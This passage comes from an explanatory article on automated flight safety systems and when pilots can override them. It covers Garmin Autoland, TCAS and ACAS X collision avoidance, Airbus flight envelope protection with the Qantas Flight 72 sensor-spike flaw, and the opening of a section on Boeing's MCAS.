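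The monitor also needs accurate data. LeClair and colleagues report that missing, corrupted or inaccurate terrain data caused nearly all the serious deficiencies first found in the military systems. With bad data, a monitor whose rules are simple and correct can still steer an aircraft away from terrain that doesn't exist.

### Emergency Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, already in use on some private aircraft, can take over a flight and complete it. It chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot appears incapacitated or the cabin loses pressure. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

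LeClair and colleagues expect regulators to accept less backup equipment in a ground collision avoidance system, as they did for Autoland, because both systems act when a catastrophe is likely without them. However, Autoland leaves the pilot much more time to respond. If it starts by mistake at cruising altitude, the pilot may have many minutes to notice and disconnect it.

The first reported use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. The Air Current reports that a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, Autoland engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell below a safe level. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin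 Autoland Activation*, quotes a Garmin statement confirming the activation and successful landing.

Autoland's automated radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* says that they chose to leave the system engaged as a "conservative judgment". Autoland had therefore taken control without their consent, and they then agreed to let it continue. The system could not detect that the pilots were well and had chosen not to override it, so it sent air traffic controllers a false report.

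ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an initial FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an "onboard emergency autoland system was activated". The quoted statement does not mention cabin pressure, so the explanation for the activation comes from the operator. Particle News' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real-World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* reported that the FAA was investigating and that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, was considering whether to investigate.

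The landing shows that Autoland can complete an emergency flight outside a test. It is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, since one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. It is also unclear whether Autoland prevented an accident, because the pilots were conscious and might have landed safely themselves.

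## Airborne collision avoidance: when the machine commands and the pilot must obey

TCAS cannot fly the manoeuvres it commands, so it works only if pilots obey at once, even when an air traffic controller has just told them to do something else.

Work on airborne collision avoidance systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The US Congress required them after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. The current type, TCAS II, gives both warnings and commands, and US airliners with more than 30 seats must carry it.

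### How TCAS II detects a threat

About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft's transponders, the devices that answer air traffic control radar. According to the FAA's 2011 booklet on the system, the replies reveal each aircraft's distance, rough direction and usually its altitude. TCAS works without help from the ground, but it cannot detect an aircraft that lacks a working transponder, and it gives no commands about one that does not report its altitude.

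TCAS measures danger in time, because a distance of five miles is safe between two slow aircraft and may not be between two fast ones. The estimated time to closest approach is called tau:

range tau (seconds) = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

vertical tau (seconds) = altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute) × 60

TCAS normally alerts the pilot only when both times fall below a threshold. This test alone would fail if two aircraft drifted together slowly. Two aircraft one mile apart and closing at 20 knots, for example, still have a range tau of three minutes. TCAS therefore also treats any aircraft within a fixed distance as close, and does the same for small differences in altitude.

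The first alert is usually a traffic advisory, a warning ("Traffic, traffic") that helps the pilot look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "Climb, climb".

| Own altitude | Warning threshold | Command threshold | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | No commands | – |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
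| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

The thresholds are shorter at low altitude because aircraft near airports routinely fly close together, and longer ones would produce many more unnecessary alerts.

TCAS chooses a command by predicting where the aircraft would be at closest approach if it climbed or descended. It gives priority to manoeuvres that do not cross the other aircraft's altitude, and picks the mildest command that gives the separation in the table. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first to select a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

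### A worked encounter

Suppose two airliners fly straight at each other at 30,000 feet, closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a mile every second. The warning comes when they are 12 miles apart, 48 seconds before they would meet, and the command follows 13 seconds later, at 8.75 miles.

TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). Reaching that rate takes about 3 seconds and moves the aircraft 39 feet. In the remaining 27 seconds it could move another 670 feet, so one pilot who obeys can create the target separation of 600 feet even if the other does nothing. If both obey, they are 600 feet apart less than 19 seconds after the command. TCAS then tells them to level off so they don't stray farther into other aircraft's airspace.

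A pilot who waited 10 seconds instead of 5 would gain about 590 feet even if the other aircraft did not respond, just short of the target. There is less room for delay at low altitude, where the threshold is 15 seconds. Even a prompt pilot there gains only about 210 of the 300 feet sought, so both aircraft have to respond.

If one pilot descends as commanded and the other descends against a command to climb, the aircraft may have no vertical separation. Doing the opposite of what the system commands is therefore much more dangerous than doing nothing.

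According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it (a risk ratio below 0.1), though it would also cause some. These findings depend on pilots responding as the system expects.

### Überlingen: two orders for one aircraft

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic control centre in Zurich was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, says that the centre's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

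The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member pointed out the command to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, even after TCAS commanded a faster climb eight seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

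Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet, so if either the Tupolev or the Boeing had stayed level, the other would have passed well below it. Either order alone could have prevented the collision.

TCAS had coordinated the two aircraft correctly, but the controller was not part of that exchange. The Boeing's crew told Zurich about their TCAS descent 23 seconds after the command, only 13 seconds before the collision. Even this crew flew more gently than TCAS assumes. They began to respond within about two seconds but took about 14 seconds from the command to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, compared with about 8 in the worked encounter.

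The BFU identified the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command as an immediate cause. But it also found that the rules on TCAS, from international regulations to airlines' own procedures, were incomplete, partly contradictory and not standardised. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the required procedure differently. The Tupolev crew therefore had no single clear rule telling them to disregard the controller.

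The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now gives TCAS commands priority over controllers' instructions, as Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes. According to the flight operations network OPSGROUP, pilots must follow the command unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, makes it unsafe.

This rule can be justified even if a controller's instruction is sometimes better than the TCAS command. TCAS gives the two aircraft compatible commands, which protect them only if each crew can count on the other to obey. A crew that follows the controller instead, however sensible the instruction sounds, may fly towards an aircraft that is following TCAS.

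TCAS could already reverse a command, but it did not deal properly with two aircraft that climbed or descended together because one pilot had disobeyed. After a near-collision in Japan in 2001 and the Überlingen collision, engineers added logic for this situation in version 7.1.

### How often pilots obey

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later measured whether pilots followed the rule. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a full year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering nine million flight hours, and found that pilots often did not fly the commands correctly. They used transponder messages to confirm each command.

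The presentation *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020) classifies a command as "followed" if the pilot achieved the required vertical speed, within a margin of error. It classifies a command as "not followed" if the vertical speed was too low, even if the pilot climbed when told to climb. It counts excessive and opposite responses separately.

Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that, by this definition, pilots followed only 38% of commands. In 58% of cases they either did not follow the command or did the opposite. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

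Some of these pilots were just slow to respond. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the command, although pilots were still flying almost a third of commands incorrectly. In the worked encounter, an aircraft that took 12 seconds to reach the required rate would still gain just over 600 feet, but at low altitude, with a 15-second threshold, it would gain less than 120 feet.

FlightGlobal reports that compliance with commands to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the commands lasted. Delay alone therefore does not explain the failures to comply. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical rate, and up to 22% went the wrong way. Eurocontrol acknowledged that the study could not directly determine how much this reduced safety. Many of the aircraft might have missed each other anyway.

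Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably. Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, and *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that they had not followed 15% of commands and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. Part of the gap could come from pilots who climbed too gently but believed they had obeyed. Pilots may also forget or leave out their mistakes.

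The most common reason pilots gave for not following a command was that they had seen the other aircraft (45% of cases). Relying on sight can be reasonable on a clear day, but a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and cannot see what TCAS has commanded the other crew to do.

The definition of compliance also matters in experiments. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time a command lasted, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Airline training may miss the hardest cases. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for commands that take them through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time.

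Some pilots did the opposite of what the alert commanded because of its wording. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a near-collision in which the pilot of a climbing Airbus A319 reacted to "Adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster. The command always meant to reduce vertical speed, but the wording did not specify whether to increase or reduce it. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

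### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus dealt with the problem by letting the autopilot fly the command. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the company added this function to the A380 and A350 years before the Eurocontrol study, partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

If the autopilot is on when the command comes, it adjusts the climb or descent while the pilots monitor it. If the pilots are flying by hand, the aircraft displays guidance for them to follow. A pilot can override the automatic manoeuvre at any time by disconnecting the autopilot and flying manually.

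An autopilot does not need five seconds to process an alarm, and it will not climb when the command is to descend. Even so, automatic response had mixed results in Pritchett and Fleming's study. It increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, which is one of the commands pilots practise least. One possible explanation is that pilots are more inclined to intervene when the autopilot flies towards the danger.

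Another Airbus function, TCAS Alert Prevention, makes the autopilot approach the assigned altitude more gently when there is traffic nearby. Airbus says this reduces the number of commands in congested airspace. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another. When it is 1,750 feet below, vertical tau is 35 seconds, so TCAS may issue a command even though the aircraft still has 750 feet to climb before it levels off as planned. At 1,500 feet per minute, vertical tau would not reach 35 seconds until the aircraft was 875 feet below, and it would level off before then.

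### ACAS X: calculating the rules

The engineers who wrote TCAS II's rules by hand had to keep adding exceptions for slow overtaking, aircraft about to level off and pilots who disobey, and each exception could affect the others. For its replacement, ACAS X, they specified how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, then had a computer calculate when to issue each command.

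The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a model in which a situation, or state, changes step by step, partly by chance and partly because of the action chosen. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action. In ACAS X, the state includes the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest horizontally and any command already on display. The possible actions are to issue one of the commands or to issue none.

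The designers assign a very high cost to a collision and much lower costs to alerts, with extra costs for disruptive changes such as reversing a command. The best action in each state is the one with the lowest expected total cost:

expected cost of a state = minimum over actions of [cost of the action + sum of (probability of each next state × its expected cost)]

The computer solves this equation by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where it is known whether the aircraft have collided, and works backwards one step at a time, using the costs from each step to find the best action in the step before.

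A simplified example shows why this can favour waiting. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a command carries a penalty of 10. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours, but nine times out of ten it will soon level off safely. If it keeps climbing and you receive no command, there is a 30% chance of a collision. A command now would reduce the overall risk to 0.2%. If the system waits and issues a command only if the aircraft keeps climbing, the risk in those cases is 1%.

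| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never issue a command | 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30 |
| Issue a command now | 10 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 12 |
| Wait, then issue a command if needed | 0.1 × (10 + 0.01 × 1,000) = 2 |

Waiting is best here because it usually makes the command unnecessary. But if a late command left a 15% risk of collision instead of 1%, waiting would carry a 16-point penalty, and the system should issue the command now.

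The computer solves the problem for a very large number of states before any aircraft flies, and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, looks up the penalty for each action and chooses the action with the lowest. Because its measurements are uncertain, it uses several possible states, weighted by their probability. It does not learn or change its table during flight.

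With this method, someone still has to decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision, but that decision is now a number in the model instead of spread across dozens of thresholds. The table can be wrong if real aircraft or pilots behave differently from those in the model.

FAA studies cited in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% over TCAS II and reduced alerts by 65% in simulations based on real encounters. ACAS X could improve safety with fewer alerts because it also uses better information, including the positions and velocities that other aircraft broadcast.

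These benefits have been shown only in simulation. RTCA, which develops US aviation equipment standards, completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but no airline was using the system as of the NTSB's January 2026 report. European regulators did not accept the standard until 2025, and no rule requires airlines to switch.

### The altitude floor and the 2025 Washington collision

Even a perfectly calculated table cannot help at altitudes where the system may not use it. TCAS II issues no commands near the ground, below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter at about 278 feet. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

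The NTSB found that the jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact, when the jet was 448 feet above the surface. The announcement did not include the helicopter's position, and no command followed. TCAS would have suppressed even the spoken warning below 400 feet.

The pilots were busy with a turning approach at night, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a warning alone. They did not detect the helicopter until about a second before the collision. The NTSB thinks they would probably have obeyed a command, because the airline trained its crews to follow one even when it contradicted a controller's instructions.

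The helicopter's transponder setting probably mattered too. About eight minutes earlier, it had switched from an older mode to Mode S, which can report whether an aircraft is airborne. According to the FAA booklet, TCAS treats an aircraft in the older mode as on the ground if it appears to be less than 360 feet up, and issues no alerts about it. If the crew had kept the old setting, the helicopter might not have triggered even the warning at its final height.

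When engineers designed TCAS, they included the inhibition because aircraft waiting to take off set off commands in aircraft that were landing. Mode S can now prevent many of these nuisance alerts, but nobody had adjusted the altitude limits accordingly. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had operated as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and inhibition altitudes.

ACAS Xa would have warned the pilots about eight seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude limits and would not have issued a command. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore simulated the encounter with lower limits, running each version at least 100 times with different surveillance errors.

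| Simulated change | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II with commands down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa with commands down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| Helicopter version (ACAS Xr) on the Black Hawk, jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

A near-collision here meant passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots always began to follow a command after five seconds, which the European radar data suggest is optimistic. The simulations replayed an encounter known to end in a collision, so they measured what lower limits could prevent but not how often those limits would interrupt safe landings.

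Those interruptions could be frequent. From October 2021 to December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month, or about 15,000 times in total, without a collision. Many of these encounters would not trigger a command even with lower limits. But pilots and controllers routinely used visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of aircraft they can see, and TCAS often issues commands in such cases. Near the runway, a command to climb means abandoning the landing, which has its own risks and may put the aircraft in conflict with other traffic.

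The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa and, if they prove safe, require airlines to fit systems that use them. It also recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners that must now carry TCAS, and spoken warnings that give the other aircraft's location. It wants ACAS Xr to be compulsory for helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is finished.

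The report mostly blamed other causes, including the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It listed the limits of the collision alerts as a contributing factor.

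## Airbus flight envelope protection and Qantas Flight 72

TCAS can command a manoeuvre, but the pilot can still fly the wrong way. An Airbus airliner's flight computers can prevent some manoeuvres, however hard the pilot pulls on the controls.

Airbus has built its airliners with fly-by-wire controls since the A320 of the late 1980s. The pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore limit or block a command. Flight envelope protection does this to keep the aircraft within a safe range of speeds, angles and loads.

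### What the computers limit

The most important limit is on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the airflow over the wing breaks up and lift falls, which is called a stall. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas Flight 72, gives the usual angle of attack for an Airbus A330 as 1 to 10 degrees, with 2 or 3 degrees in cruise.

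The A320 and A330 have similar limits:

| Quantity | Limit | What the pilot experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Just below the stall | Pulling the sidestick fully back holds the maximum angle |
| Bank | 67° | The aircraft rolls no further, and returns to 33° if the pilot lets go |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | The nose stops moving |
| Load, flaps retracted | 2.5 g to −1 g | The aircraft pulls up or pushes over no harder |

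The bank and load limits are consistent, because a level turn at 67° of bank takes about 2.5 g. The computers also raise the nose if the aircraft flies too fast.

These hard protections apply in full only in what Airbus calls normal law. If certain sensors or computers fail, the aircraft changes to alternate law, which drops some protections, including the one for angle of attack. After further failures it changes to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the sidestick directly. The computers therefore lose authority when they detect that they lack reliable data.

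Angle-of-attack protection does more than block a pilot's command. If the measured angle is too high, the computers push the nose down by themselves.

### Why Boeing lets the pilot push through

Boeing's 777 and 787 are also fly-by-wire, but their protections are soft. If a 777 pilot banks beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, though the pilot can bank further by turning it harder. Near a stall, the control column becomes heavier, but the pilot can still pull into the stall.

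The case for this design is that the pilot is responsible for the flight and designers can't foresee every emergency. A frequently cited example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its pilots pulled about 5 g during the recovery, twice the Airbus limit, and damaged the aircraft but landed it. By the pull-up formula for the F-16, a recovery at 2.5 g loses about 2.7 times as much height as one at 5 g from the same speed and dive angle.

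Airbus argues that a pilot in an emergency has no time to find the aircraft's limits by feel. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the sidestick all the way back and get the aircraft's maximum safe performance. Without a hard limit, a pilot may pull too hard and stall, or pull too gently for fear of stalling. A pilot who pulls 2 g when 2.5 g is available loses 50% more height than one who pulls the full 2.5 g.

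The case for letting pilots override the limits is stronger for load than for angle of attack. Exceeding the load limit may sometimes be worthwhile, because damaging the aircraft is better than crashing it. Exceeding the stall angle gains nothing, because the wing then produces less lift. A hard limit on angle of attack can still do harm if the computers hold the aircraft short of the true limit or use an incorrect value for the angle.

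The dispute is hard to settle by comparing accident rates, because the two companies' aircraft also differ in their cockpits, their other automation and the airlines that fly them. In Muslim and Itoh's driving experiments, which offer an indirect comparison, hard protection worked better than soft protection only when the system could detect the danger.

### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 struck a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

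Just before the aircraft touched the water, he had to raise the nose to slow the descent. The aircraft was slow and had no engine thrust, so this risked a stall that would have dropped it into the river. Angle-of-attack protection prevented a stall, even though he held the sidestick fully back in the last 50 feet. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* gives a touchdown speed of about 125 knots and an angle of attack of about 13°.

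However, the nose didn't rise as far as the stall limit would have allowed. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the angle of attack was still about 3.5° below the maximum for the aircraft's weight and configuration. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes investigation documents that attribute this to a damping feature in the control software. The feature operates in angle-of-attack protection mode and suppresses the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed and back. Below 100 feet, it weakened the aircraft's response when Sullenberger pulled back on the sidestick. The aircraft hit the water descending at about 750 feet per minute.

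According to the FAA's account, the protection "inhibited the flare", the final raising of the nose. The NTSB wrote, more mildly, that the protection can weaken a pilot's inputs. It also wrote that the aircraft gave its maximum performance for its weight and configuration at the time, which presumably means the most the control software allowed.

With soft protection, Sullenberger might have gained a few more degrees and a gentler landing, or he might have pulled too far and stalled. The NTSB recommended that airlines teach Airbus pilots how the protection can affect the aircraft's pitch response. That training would help pilots know what to expect, but it would not give them the missing 3.5°.

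### How a false reading got through on Qantas Flight 72

Unlike in the Hudson landing, the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 received incorrect data. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send brief false values, or spikes. These units supply measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down.

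An A330 has three of these units so that its computers can detect when one is wrong. For most measurements, the computers use the middle of the three values. If the units report 2, 2 and 50, the middle value is 2 and the error has no effect.

Majority voting among three sensors works less well for angle of attack because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the nose, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the computers rejected a correct left-hand sensor because the two on the right were temporarily wrong. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm for the A330 and A340, and the redesign contained the flaw that caused the Qantas accident.

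As the ATSB describes it, the algorithm worked like this:

1. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle value for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 suddenly moved too far from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
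4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2, without limiting the change or checking whether the sensors agreed. They then returned to step 2.

The computers accepted a false reading if one short spike started the 1.2-second waiting period and another was present when it ended. A single short spike did no harm because it was over before the waiting period ended. A sensor stuck at a false value did no harm either, because the computers rejected it after 1 second.

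Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value during a rapid manoeuvre, so the software then had to take a new one instead of waiting again.

Airbus later reproduced the first dive in a simulation:

| Time after the first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | A spike, then normal, then another spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (the old value) |
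| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on how fast the average could change was meant to keep out sudden false readings, but because one had already got through, the limit slowed the return to the correct value.

At 26° the computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall, and two functions responded. Angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that control pitch, by 4°. A separate function, which counters an aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6°.

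A larger error would have caused a gentler dive, because the computers would have changed to alternate law and switched off angle-of-attack protection if the average of sensors 1 and 2 had exceeded 30°. With sensor 2 reading 2.3°, a spike above about 58° on sensor 1 would have been enough.

### Two dives the crew could not stop

The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his command had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. He then regained control, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in all before it began to climb.

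The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. More than 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened.

Soft protection might have shortened the dive, but it probably would not have prevented most of these injuries. The flight recorder measured a peak of −0.8 g. At that acceleration, a person with a metre of space overhead would hit the ceiling in about half a second, which leaves even an alert pilot hardly any time to react.

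Less than three minutes later, the aircraft dived again. This time at least four spikes got past the filter in a more complicated pattern, and the captain could not control pitch for about 2.8 seconds. This dive was milder because the aircraft changed to alternate law during it. The nose reached 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

The crew could have prevented both dives by switching off the air data from the faulty unit, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that they should. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded together, although an aircraft is almost never too slow and too fast at once, and fault messages kept replacing one another on the screen. None of them indicated that the flight controls were at risk. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to find the right switch in two minutes.

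In December 2008, the same fault as on Flight 72 appeared on another Qantas A330, after Airbus had issued a procedure for it. The pilots switched off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus pilots can therefore override a protection by switching off the data it relies on, if they know which data is false.

### Why the safeguards failed

The A330 has three primary flight computers, each with two channels that check each other's calculations. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so a programming mistake by one team should not appear in both. But the flaw was in the specification that both teams worked from.

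During the first dive, the channels produced different results because they sampled the sensor data at slightly different times. The system then transferred control of the elevators from the first computer to another, which ran the same algorithm on the same false data and commanded the second dive. Backup computers, which protect against the failure of one computer, give little protection against a flaw in the algorithm they share.

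Airbus's engineers had foreseen the outcome in their safety assessment, which listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classified it as hazardous. The only cause they identified was two units sending false data at the same time, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They believed that the failure of a single unit could not cause such a command.

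The analysis of how the unit might fail did not include repeated spikes, and Airbus had never seen them. The ATSB thinks systematically testing many input values, especially as the algorithm switched between modes, might have exposed the flaw. It acknowledges that nobody could test every combination of inputs to a whole flight control system, but systematic testing is more practical for a small change to one algorithm.

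The spikes probably occurred because the unit attached the labels of some measurements to the values of others. Investigators never found out what triggered this fault. They considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

### How rare the failure was, and the repair

The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and this was the only known case. The unit's fault had occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. In September 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft had sent spikes for half an hour without affecting the flight path.

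One case in 28 million hours is below the limit in European guidance, which allowed a hazardous failure up to once in 10 million hours, so the ATSB concluded that the design had met the requirement. But a single case is statistically compatible with any rate from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, which is twice the limit. Airbus had also set itself a stricter target of less than one in a billion hours. If the design had met that target, the chance of seeing even one case in 28 million hours would have been less than 3%.

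The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, angle-of-attack protection waits 2 seconds before it acts, and the computers reject a sensor that is wrong for more than 1 second, so spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection at that height. The other function does not operate at landing speeds. In simulations of a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

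The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the repair. Airbus issued its first procedure for crews eight days after the accident, then rewrote the software. The new version still averages the readings from sensors 1 and 2 but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It also rejects air data from a sensor's unit for the rest of the flight if that sensor's readings jump about. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. Airbus changed only how the computers check the data, so the protection kept its full authority over the pilot.

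### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

A later incident looked similar but seems to have had a different cause. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost height and diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which does not name the airline, describes a brief, limited pitch-down during which the autopilot stayed on. It lists a malfunction in an elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, as a possible contributing factor. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) reports that one combination of hardware and software in this computer was vulnerable to solar flares. On 28 November 2025 EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers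 before the next flight, because an uncommanded elevator movement could in the worst case overload the aircraft's structure. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied the order to 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work. The Qantas computers worked as designed and responded to a false angle of attack, whereas here the computer itself may have malfunctioned and produced a corrupted command. Neither regulator mentions a protection acting on false data. Better checks on the sensors, which solved the Qantas problem, would not stop a computer from corrupting a command after receiving correct readings.

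## MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On Qantas Flight 72, false angle-of-attack data could push the nose down only after passing a filter that compared three sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service with a function, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and at high angles of attack the engines and their redesigned housings tend to push the nose up further. Boeing countered this with changes to the aircraft's shape and with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aim was to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*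 (2019). Airline pilots rarely fly at such angles, so MCAS should hardly ever have activated.

### How the original version worked

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators on the stabiliser's rear edge. If they have to keep pulling, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser until they no longer need to pull. They do this with electric switches on the control wheel or, more slowly, by turning a wheel beside their seat.

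MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then tilted the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full movement took about nine seconds. When the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

A pilot could stop or reverse the stabiliser movement with the electric trim switches. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS activated again, starting from the new position. In a real manoeuvre the angle falls as the nose comes down, so one activation should normally be enough. A broken sensor may keep reporting a high angle wherever the nose is pointing, in which case MCAS keeps activating.

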